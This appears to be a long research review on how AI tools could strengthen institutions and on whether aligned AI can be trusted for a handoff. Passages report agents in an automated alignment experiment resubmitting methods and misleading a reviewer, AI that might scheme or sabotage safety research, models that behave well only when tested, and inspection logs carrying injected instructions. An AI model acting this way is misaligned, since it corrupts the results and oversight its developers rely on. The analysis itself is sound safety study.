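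An AI could try to correct for this by considering many background factors at once. Testing whether it succeeds is hard because nobody can rerun history. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

Forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts think these errors are related and may not continue. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, fails in a field that changes so quickly. An institution that wants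 to know when to stop AI development would be relying on the kind of forecast that has performed worst.

AI forecasts can be much cheaper and faster than human ones. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An official could therefore request forecasts for dozens of versions of a policy. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks this could matter more than accuracy, because a single probability does little to help someone choose between options or see what would change the outcome.

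### Checking claims

AI can also check claims by looking for evidence and giving a verdict with reasons. But an accurate checker doesn't necessarily make its users better informed. In a 2024 experiment with about 2,000 Americans, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. The model identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, yet on average participants became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

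Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the experiment suggests that an agency should test both whether the AI's advice is right and what its staff conclude from it.

### Mediation and negotiation

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. It works as follows:

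1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In the main comparison, with 439 people in 75 groups, the AI and a human mediator from each group each wrote a statement based on the same opinions. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. Independent judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the AI's mediation. The researchers obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative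 sample of about 200 people.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The advantage might therefore disappear against an experienced diplomat, but most committees and local councils don't have one. The participants also never talked to each other. They agreed on a text, which is less than the mutual understanding Habermas had in mind. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledged that the system doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a well-written statement of that belief.

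Nothing depended on the result, so the participants had little to gain by lying. Later field trials involved more serious matters. Konya and colleagues (2025) used language models and online discussions with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported. This level of agreement is remarkable given the war, but the participants already worked for peace and could not commit either government.

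In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for its future and voted more than a million times on each other's proposals. AI then sorted and summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. Few local governments could read so many contributions without AI. However, the participants chose to take part, so they may not represent all residents, and ideas that almost everyone likes rarely hold up a decision.

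Negotiation is hard because the parties want different things and have reasons to hide what they want. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes giving each party an AI delegate that learns its priorities and bargains through a neutral mediating system. The delegate returns with a proposed deal and explains what the party would have to give up to get more. This could help most when there are many issues. Ten countries negotiating over eight issues with three options each have 6,561 possible packages. Delegates could score every package, including the many that diplomats wouldn't have time to discuss.

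Even a neutral mediator can't make everyone honest. Suppose a seller will accept anything above 40, a buyer will pay up to 60, and the mediator splits the difference at 50. The buyer gains 10. If the buyer claims a limit of 45 instead, the price falls to 42.5 and the buyer gains 17.5. But if the seller's minimum were 48, the same lie would prevent a deal that would have helped both. Economists have proved that no voluntary arrangement can remove this problem in general without an outside subsidy. Forethought hopes to make lying less useful and harder to plan. It considers current delegates neither secure nor loyal enough for high-stakes negotiations.

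### An inspector that reveals only the answer

AI could also check whether parties keep an agreement. Rivals fear that human inspectors would leak their methods, but an AI inspector could read a company's training logs and then have its memory of them erased.

Suppose that two laboratories agree not to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations on any training run before July. Each laboratory loads its logs, chip inventory and electricity records onto a secure computer. An AI that both have approved compares these records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports "kept", "broken" or "unclear", and the computer deletes the data. For this to work, each laboratory has to trust that:

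- **The records are complete.** The other laboratory could leave out a secret data centre, and no amount of intelligence can find a run in logs that don't mention it. Outside evidence, such as chip sales and power meters, would still be necessary.
- **The agreed AI is the one running.** Someone could replace it with a version that always reports "kept".
- **The computer reveals nothing else.** A hidden connection or a copy of the data would expose the secrets that the arrangement exists to protect.
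- **The AI judges correctly.** The logs could contain false entries or text that instructs the AI to ignore a forbidden run.
- **The AI is neutral.** A laboratory may fear that a model built by its rival has a hidden bias. (Whether anyone can rule that out is part of the wider problem of trusting AI.)
- **The answer has consequences.** If nobody has agreed what happens after "broken", the inspection may achieve very little.

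The two laboratories should also fix the wording of the question in advance. If one laboratory could ask a new yes-or-no question every day, 20 answers could distinguish between about a million possible values of a secret setting.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype from late 2026 that can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. One advanced chip can process about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second while producing the proof, and checking the proof for a short request takes about 17 seconds. At 110 tokens per second, one chip would take around 25 hours to read 10 million tokens of logs, if the system works as well with long documents.

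FlashProve needs roughly 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That would be far too much for everyday use but perhaps acceptable for an inspection twice a year. A proof of the model's identity doesn't show whether the logs are true or the model's judgement is sound. Anthropic and its partners also don't promise that their paper, formal proofs and working code all match.

Other researchers are working on related methods. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's models or equipment (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert,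 judged in December that the technical tools were not yet ready for a treaty (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026).

People could do some of this work sooner. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) reports that the charity SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to encourage AI laboratories to help inspect each other for dangers such as a model escaping before release. An independent organisation would lead each inspection and hire a rival laboratory to supply experts, computing power and AI. This would ease the shortage of qualified inspectors, but a laboratory would have to let its competitor's staff in, which a confidential AI inspector could avoid.

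### Drafting, casework and supervision

The evidence from administration is more mixed. Legislators can use AI to find provisions in a body of law that are obsolete or contradict each other. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used a tool from Stanford University to find the reports that the city's laws require officials to write. After staff had reviewed about 500 of them, he proposed dropping or merging more than a third. But people who knew how the city worked had to decide which reports still served a purpose, and removing any of them required a vote.

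The British government ran one of the largest trials of AI for everyday office work. It gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, for the last three months of 2024. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. If they were right, the total saving would equal the work of about 1,200 extra officials, but they may have overlooked the time they spent correcting the AI.

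The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial of the same product and found that officials summarised and wrote some documents faster, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. It found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. The trial used a 2024 assistant, and newer ones are much better at analysis. But the result also shows that doing individual tasks faster doesn't automatically speed up decisions. If a case takes 10 weeks, with 4 spent on reading and drafting and 6 on waiting for hearings and signatures, an AI that makes the reading and drafting ten times faster only reduces the total to 6.4 weeks.

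Processing cases with little human review can be disastrous. From 2013 to 2015, the US state of Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It compared records from workers and employers and often treated a discrepancy as fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93 per cent were wrong. An automated system applies a mistake to every case it handles, so it can harm far more people than a caseworker who misunderstands a rule, who may harm hundreds. MiDAS was much simpler than current AI, but a better system could still do great damage if the people it judged had no quick way to appeal.

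AI can help supervise companies by predicting which ones are most likely to break the rules. Hino and colleagues (2018) used past records to predict which American factories and treatment plants were most likely to violate water pollution rules. If environmental agencies had sent inspectors to the sites with the highest predicted risk, they would have found more than seven times as many violations as they actually did. Under more realistic conditions, in which every site might still be inspected and each state kept its own budget, they would have found twice as many.

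A pilot in a city inspections department produced a less encouraging result than that calculation. Kim and colleagues found that algorithms predicted violations substantially better than the existing method did. But inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to pursue the department's other aims, and their decisions did not improve.

### The case for building these tools early

Markets will supply many useful tools on their own, but perhaps too late. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people worried about catastrophe should speed up three groups of AI applications: tools that help people understand new dangers, tools that help them coordinate, and tools that reduce specific risks, such as AI for alignment research or for detecting new diseases.

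Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think outsiders could speed up a very profitable application by only a few weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Outsiders could, for example, collect data to train a negotiation tool, create tests that developers can compete on, persuade companies to devote computing power to it, or design an interface that diplomats would want to use. Most of this doesn't require anyone else's agreement. They suggested that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications.

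Their argument depends heavily on timing. Suppose a negotiation tool will be ready in 30 months without help, or in 26 with extra funding. The funding affects whether the tool is ready for the decisive talks only if they begin during those four months, because any earlier the tool would not be ready even with the funding, and any later it would be ready without it. If the talks were equally likely to begin at any time over five years, the chance of this would be about 7 per cent. The funding could still be an excellent investment if the talks were important enough, and experience with an early version might improve later ones.

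*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the later Forethought work, describes six designs in much more detail, along with what could prevent each from working.

| Design | What the AI would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people privately and propose next steps | People may lie or plant hidden instructions |
| Automated negotiation | Bargain for each party through a neutral mediator | Weak security, and delegates that flatter their users |
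| Easy arbitration | Settle a contract dispute and release the money, with human appeal | Judging conflicting evidence, and acceptance by courts |
| Background networking | Find people who would benefit from working together | Surveillance if data is open, collusion if it is secret |
| Democratic oversight | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Access to the records, and tampering with them |
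| Confidential monitoring | Check a deal without disclosing private data | Very high demands on reliability |

Forethought uses the British Post Office to illustrate the need for democratic oversight. The Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people. An AI with access to internal records might have detected that the Post Office's own evidence did not support its confidence in the system. But the Post Office would have had strong reasons to resist such access, so Parliament would probably have needed to require it. Using AI to expose an institution's failures therefore depends on another institution strong enough to impose it and respond to the findings.

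Forethought acknowledges that the same designs could help people collude or plan a coup, so it wants developers to choose particular versions carefully instead of accelerating everything.

### What happens where capacity is missing

Field experience so far suggests that AI is more useful for extending an institution that works than for replacing one that doesn't, so the places with the weakest institutions may not have the most to gain from it. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined eight non-profit AI projects in health care, education, farming and law across seven countries, and interviewed 17 of the developers and specialists who worked on them.

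The largest project, PROMPTS, answers questions from about 350,000 pregnant women and new mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria by text message. The project began deployments only after signing agreements with county governments, and it used the counties' names so that women would recognise a trusted public service. The AI relied heavily on staff, who labelled about 100,000 past messages so that it could recognise emergencies, and on human experts, who still handled medical questions.

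VetBot, which advises Indian farmers about their animals, relied on volunteers, had no government support and reached fewer than 500 users. It started in 2025, so it had less time to reach users than PROMPTS, which introduced its AI in 2023. But a reading test that also started in 2025, with support from staff and partner organisations, reached about 5,000 children.

Institutions also had to keep supplying the AI with information. ASHABot, an assistant for Indian health workers, couldn't answer questions about a new benefit for families with baby girls until specialists noticed the gap and added the rules. In another project, teachers would only use AI lesson plans that followed their state's official format. If a government doesn't publish clear rules or update its records, such a system has little information to use.

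Dennison and colleagues chose their cases deliberately and spoke mainly to people who had built the systems, so their study can't measure how much institutional support matters. Its findings fit an older observation that technology tends to amplify existing capacity instead of substituting for it. Otis and colleagues found a similar pattern among individuals in a randomised trial that gave several hundred Kenyan business owners an AI adviser. They found no average effect on performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they sought help with harder problems.

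AI can still make up for missing capacity if the task is narrow and the organisation can use the result. One of the eight projects had helped translate about 120,000 court judgments from English, which would have taken human translators far longer. Courts still had to approve each translation, and a disclaimer stated that the translations had no legal force. Cheap forecasts could help a small ministry that can't afford a research department, if someone there asks the right questions and has the authority to act on the answers.

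Governments have also been slow to adopt AI. When the UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023, 37 per cent had deployed any AI, usually for one or two purposes. In March 2025 a parliamentary committee reported that an estimated 28 per cent of central government's computer systems were outdated, and that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service had advertised in 2024 remained unfilled. Use has grown since then, but outdated systems and staff shortages make AI harder to introduce, and both take a long time to fix.

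Businesses face fewer of these obstacles. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October 2026 that hedge funds were the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they could make money from them immediately. The forecasting company Mantic had also worked for the British government, but Forethought expects governments and diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than companies do. It also warns that tools that use a lot of computing power may mainly help wealthy users.

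An AI company might have excellent forecasts and automated negotiators before the agency that regulates it does. Both would have become more capable, but the company would have gained more, and the agency would find it harder to keep up. Governments can reduce this gap by hiring technical staff, fixing their records and running small trials before a crisis. These ordinary administrative tasks require some of the capacity that AI might otherwise supply.

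## Whether aligned AI can arrive in time and be trusted

Producing aligned AI may require capable institutions, because someone has to pay for safety research, inspect the results and stop dangerous projects. But if institutions need aligned AI to become capable, it is hard to see how either could come first.

The circle is inescapable only if each side needs the other in finished form. San Francisco's officials didn't have to wait for anyone to solve alignment before they used AI to find unnecessary reports, because they could check each suggestion themselves. People might therefore escape the circle in small steps:

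1. Developers build a modestly capable AI system whose work people can still check.
2. Researchers use it to study safety, and institutions use it to make better decisions, such as which companies to inspect.
3. These improvements allow developers to build and check a somewhat more capable system safely.
4. The new system helps with the one after it.

This works only if safety improves fast enough. Suppose a developer's best model is at level 8 on a capability scale, the developer can safely handle models up to level 10, and each new model is 2 levels above the last. If each generation of AI helps raise the safe limit by 3 levels, the margin grows from 2 levels to 5 over three generations. If each generation helps raise it by only 1 level, the margin disappears after two generations, and the third new model, at level 14, exceeds the limit of 13.

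Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops: more capable AI speeds up AI development, and safe access to more capable AI speeds up the work of making AI safe. He worries most that AI will take over capabilities research while safety research still depends on people.

### AI for AI safety

Carlsmith calls the stepwise approach "AI for AI safety". It means using AI labour to improve civilization's ability to handle the alignment problem, by doing alignment research, evaluating risks, protecting the outside world or helping people hold back dangerous development. The best time to do this is a "sweet spot" when AI can do a lot of good safety work but can't yet overpower its overseers. Changes outside the AI, such as better computer security, could extend this period.

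Carlsmith's main goal for the period is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the same work. It may be much easier, and the AI would work faster than human researchers and could be copied. Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do expert alignment research, so someone will probably have a capable enough system before a catastrophe but may fail to get good work out of it safely.

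One reason for failure is that people may be unable to tell good work from bad. An AI might tell its evaluators what they want to hear, cheat on the measure of success, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluation varies a lot with the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives false answers, and some resembles ordinary science, in which experiments can show that a hypothesis is wrong. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future superintelligence would reason, is the hardest to evaluate because people can test it only by thinking about it. He hopes that AI will do a huge amount of the experimental work first, including experiments on better ways to evaluate the conceptual work.

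Carlsmith is less worried about evaluation in several other uses of AI, including forecasting, cybersecurity and chip monitoring. This supports part of the foundation claim. A regulator can compare an AI's forecasts with what happened, so it could benefit from AI before anyone solves the hardest alignment problems.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic about alignment research itself. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because much of the work has no clear standard of success. Adding more AI reviewers might not help. If ten reviewers each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be less than one in 100,000. If they were copies of one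 model with the same blind spot, the chance would still be 30 per cent.

Capabilities research may also be easier to automate for reasons that more effort can't change. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Developers can also usually try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable. Carlsmith's partial answer is that companies need to solve many of the same evaluation problems to make AI useful. But he agrees that a mistake in a safety assessment may be much harder to recover from than a failed training run.

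An AI that was scheming against its developers might also sabotage safety research, by deliberately doing it badly or by withholding good work it could do. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and hoped that the first systems able to do expert research wouldn't be either. The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to take good behaviour for granted. If developers did find that their AI was scheming, he thinks they should first look for a different plan, such as holding back development. He considers using the AI anyway, for work that people could check very thoroughly, frightening and at best a temporary measure.

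Developers may also have the right AI but too little time or political will to use it well. They need computing power, staff and good examples of alignment research, and such examples are scarce because the field is young. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12 per cent of the computing power used for the AI-driven part of that research. At OpenAI, the documented time that researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. These figures show some willingness to invest, but nobody knows what share would be enough.

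Carlsmith accepts that companies could use "AI for AI safety" as cover for dangerous development, or become complacent because they expect AI to solve their problems. He still favours the approach because he doubts that people can count on alignment being easy or on a very long pause. But he thinks extra time would still be extremely valuable even if AI could do all the research.

### An experiment with automated researchers

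In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI can do some of this research. They asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in small models that anyone can download. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was on its fellowship programme.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
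|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it has privately recognised as false |
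| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. Another AI checked that the method followed the rules, which included a ban on copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see the scores and build on each other's ideas.

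The score was the percentage of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that training closed. A model that rose from 40 per cent to 70 per cent on a test had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores by taking their geometric mean, which favours improvement on all the tests. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another would count as 40 per cent overall, and if any test showed no improvement, the overall score would be zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

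The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced nearly all the failures in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

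The comparison favours the AI because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors of about 5 points, the luckiest would look about 13 points better than it was. That could explain a narrow win, but not a difference as large as the one for deception. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI can supply promising methods on a scale people can't match, and that people can then refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

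A smaller experiment comes closer to the stepwise escape, because the AI being trained was slightly more capable than the AI doing the research. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The retrained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to guide its work, while Anthropic had to prepare the released model for much more than these ten failures.

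Another AI monitored the agents and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. The monitor may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that pursued high scores more aggressively might manipulate the tests.

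These results are good evidence that AI can already help with the first step, in which people know what is wrong and can measure it. They provide very little evidence about failures that nobody has discovered or that appear only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect harder failures to need much longer experiments, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities even if AI does both kinds of research.

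### Would institutions have enough time?

One objection in online discussions of the foundation claim is that large institutions couldn't change enough, even with AI's help, if AI that could cause an existential catastrophe came less than about three years after AI that could greatly improve institutions. In that case, the argument goes, making them more competent isn't a realistic route to safety.

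Three years is only a rough guess. It sounds plausible for a ministry that has to replace its computer systems and hire technical staff, but some institutions move faster. Biologists arranged and ended their pause on recombinant DNA in less than a year, and OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. A few small institutions with the right powers might adapt in time even if most governments could not.

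Slow adoption uses up part of the interval. If an agency needed 24 months to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff, it would benefit from the system for only 6 months of a 30-month interval. Delaying the dangerous AI by a year would triple that to 18 months. Delay and AI assistance can therefore make each other more useful, but only if the agency can use the assisting AI during the delay.

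The length of the interval depends heavily on how soon AI can do AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint, the estimate uses a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. "Leading" is level 4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

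OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the rate for the shorter tasks kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028. But two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

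The agents' success rate also varied a lot by type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

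People still supplied most of the main ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in the initial stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

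None of these figures measures how much faster research as a whole has become. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time, and everything else went at its old speed, Anthropic's research would be only about 35 per cent faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct it. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which created the index, estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and models, but neither is a sign of explosive acceleration yet.

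Both companies also measured themselves, and neither measured whether governments are becoming more competent. The evidence makes a short interval more plausible but doesn't show when it began or will end. Someone who believes the three-year argument should doubt the foundation claim more than they did a year ago, but the figures don't refute that claim.

### Casper and Habryka

Casper expects AI to bring a series of challenges that test people's ability to adapt, rather than one critical period that decides everything, so the work of keeping it safe will never end. He considers it unlikely that one group will use AI to take over the world, because power is embedded in complicated structures that are hard to overthrow. He says nuclear weapons might have allowed global control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it. If AI spreads to many groups instead, societies will always need institutions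 that can deal with malicious and careless developers.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that this makes little sense if people succeed in controlling or aligning very powerful AI. He doubts that the world would still have today's coordination problems once it had systems vastly more competent than people. He expects a crucial period of a few decades at most, in which humanity hands control to some kind of successor, such as AI or people with enhanced intelligence. Much of the work of making that go well would be technical.

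Casper thought the disagreement with Habryka was about whether human institutions would inevitably lose control to a small regime, and warned that people can use such a belief to justify harmful actions. Habryka denied meaning this. He said people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, and could do so honestly and with less harm than in the past, but added that he doesn't expect this to happen.

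They differ over how intelligence affects coordination. Habryka treats most failures of coordination as failures of competence, which more intelligence would correct. That is plausible where governments can't find a good agreement or check whether others keep it, but less so where their interests conflict. Even a very clever suspect in the prisoner's dilemma would confess. The economists' proof that some worthwhile bargains will fail already assumes perfectly rational parties, so greater intelligence wouldn't remove the obstacle by itself. More capable AI would have to change the situation, for example by making it possible to verify what each side is hiding.

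Habryka and Casper also differ on who would have the new intelligence. Habryka imagines it transforming the institutions that govern society, while Casper imagines it spreading among rivals, including reckless ones. If it strengthened attackers and defenders equally, society could be much smarter and still have the same conflicts.

They also mean different things by the survival of institutions. Habryka says he cares whether institutions make good decisions, not whether the existing ones continue. He compares replacing them to how the internet and democracy changed the way governments work, and accepts that something like institutional challenges will remain afterwards. So they partly disagree about whether a problem has ended once people have passed it to their successors.

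Even if Habryka is right about the long run, today's institutions would have to manage the decades before the transfer. His argument could make those institutions more important, since their mistakes before then might be permanent. Another participant in the discussion thought Casper's attitude was especially sensible if survival depends on a fairly long pause, which today's institutions would have to organise.

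### What people would have to know before a handoff

Deference to AI can be partial. For example, an agency might rely on an AI's forecasts without checking them while its staff still choose the policy. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2026) is mainly about full deference, a handoff after which AI systems do almost all the work of developing their successors, dealing with other dangers and making strategic decisions. Carlsmith points out that AI could equal the best human researchers without a handoff, because people could let the research continue and intervene when they noticed a problem.

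On Greenblatt's account, people would need good reason to believe several things about an AI before handing over to it:

- It is not secretly working against its overseers, and does not behave well only because it recognises a test.
- It tries to do what they want even on huge, vague tasks whose results they can't check.
- It has good judgement where there is little feedback, as when it has to choose a strategy or foresee a new danger.
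- It will accept correction and shutdown from the people or body in charge.
- It will stay this way while thousands of copies do work that would take people years or decades.

People can check an AI's answers only on tasks they understand, and have to infer how it will behave on the others. Some of the most important tasks, such as building a more intelligent successor, are too dangerous to try as an experiment. Greenblatt expects tests to help developers improve their systems but doubts that the tests will provide high assurance. Commercial pressure is least likely to remove failures that appear only on long tasks nobody can check.

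Greenblatt doesn't think the AI has to be perfect at the start. If it is aligned and wise enough, it will make its successors more aligned and wiser, and they will do the same for theirs. He calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". People would no longer check each step, so a serious flaw in the first system could persist or grow. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but much less sure how hard it would be to reach.

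He recommends handing over to AI that is not much more capable than the best human experts, because he expects more capable systems to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. AI at the level he recommends could still work very quickly. If it ran 30 times as fast as people, one month would give it the equivalent of two and a half years to study how to make the next generation safe.

Experts on AI safety disagree strongly, which might suggest that an AI with expert-level judgement wouldn't be good enough. Greenblatt replies that human researchers doing the work would have the same problem. He thinks that poor choices might make the work several times slower without ruining it, and that AI could pursue several strategies at once. This answer is reasonable if there is time to recover from a bad choice, but less reassuring if one of the strategies is to build something that can't be undone.

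Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, AI would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over other dangers. This estimate depends heavily on the good start. If developers had only an even chance of achieving it, the overall chance of success would be about 45 per cent, plus any chance of recovering from a bad start. He considers a rushed handoff to AI extremely risky and thinks a few years of slower progress would make the necessary tests much easier.

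OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results, but before a handoff, people must also judge whether they can believe good results and whether the remaining risk is lower than the risk of waiting. If a handoff had a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and waiting had a 50 per cent chance because a reckless rival was close behind, a responsible developer might hand over. If a treaty restrained the rival and cut the risk of waiting to 20 per cent, the same handoff would be a mistake because it would double the risk of catastrophe.

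## How aligned AI could weaken institutions

An AI system could pass every test before a handoff and still damage the institutions that use it. Leaders depend on workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. That dependence helps keep institutions serving the public. AI that does what its users want can remove that dependence without anyone giving a malicious instruction.

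### Losing leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow version of this, with no moment at which anyone seizes power. Companies pay attention to people because they need workers and customers. States do so because they need taxes, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. Elections and consumer choice are the visible controls, but this underlying need gives leaders a reason to respect them. The process runs roughly as follows:

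1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and companies that refuse lose business.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so the government relies on taxing AI companies instead of workers.
3. AI takes over much of the administration, the police and the army.
4. A strike or a mass resignation now costs the government little, so it has less reason to give people what they want.
5. Those who profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

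Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison may understate the problem, because even an oil state needs people to serve as soldiers and police. It may also overstate the problem, because weak institutions can be the reason a country never developed other industries. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence of this kind.

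*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which people bargain with an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI has a selfish reason to leave people what they need only while the share of resources it would lose by doing without them and fighting them is larger than the share they need. The same condition applies to a selfish ruler whose AI is perfectly obedient. Suppose people need 20 per cent of national output to live well. If the ruler would lose 40 per cent of output without their work and another 10 per cent in fighting them, the ruler does better by providing for them. If automation cuts the loss of work to 5 per cent, the ruler would lose 15 per cent by abandoning them and save 20.

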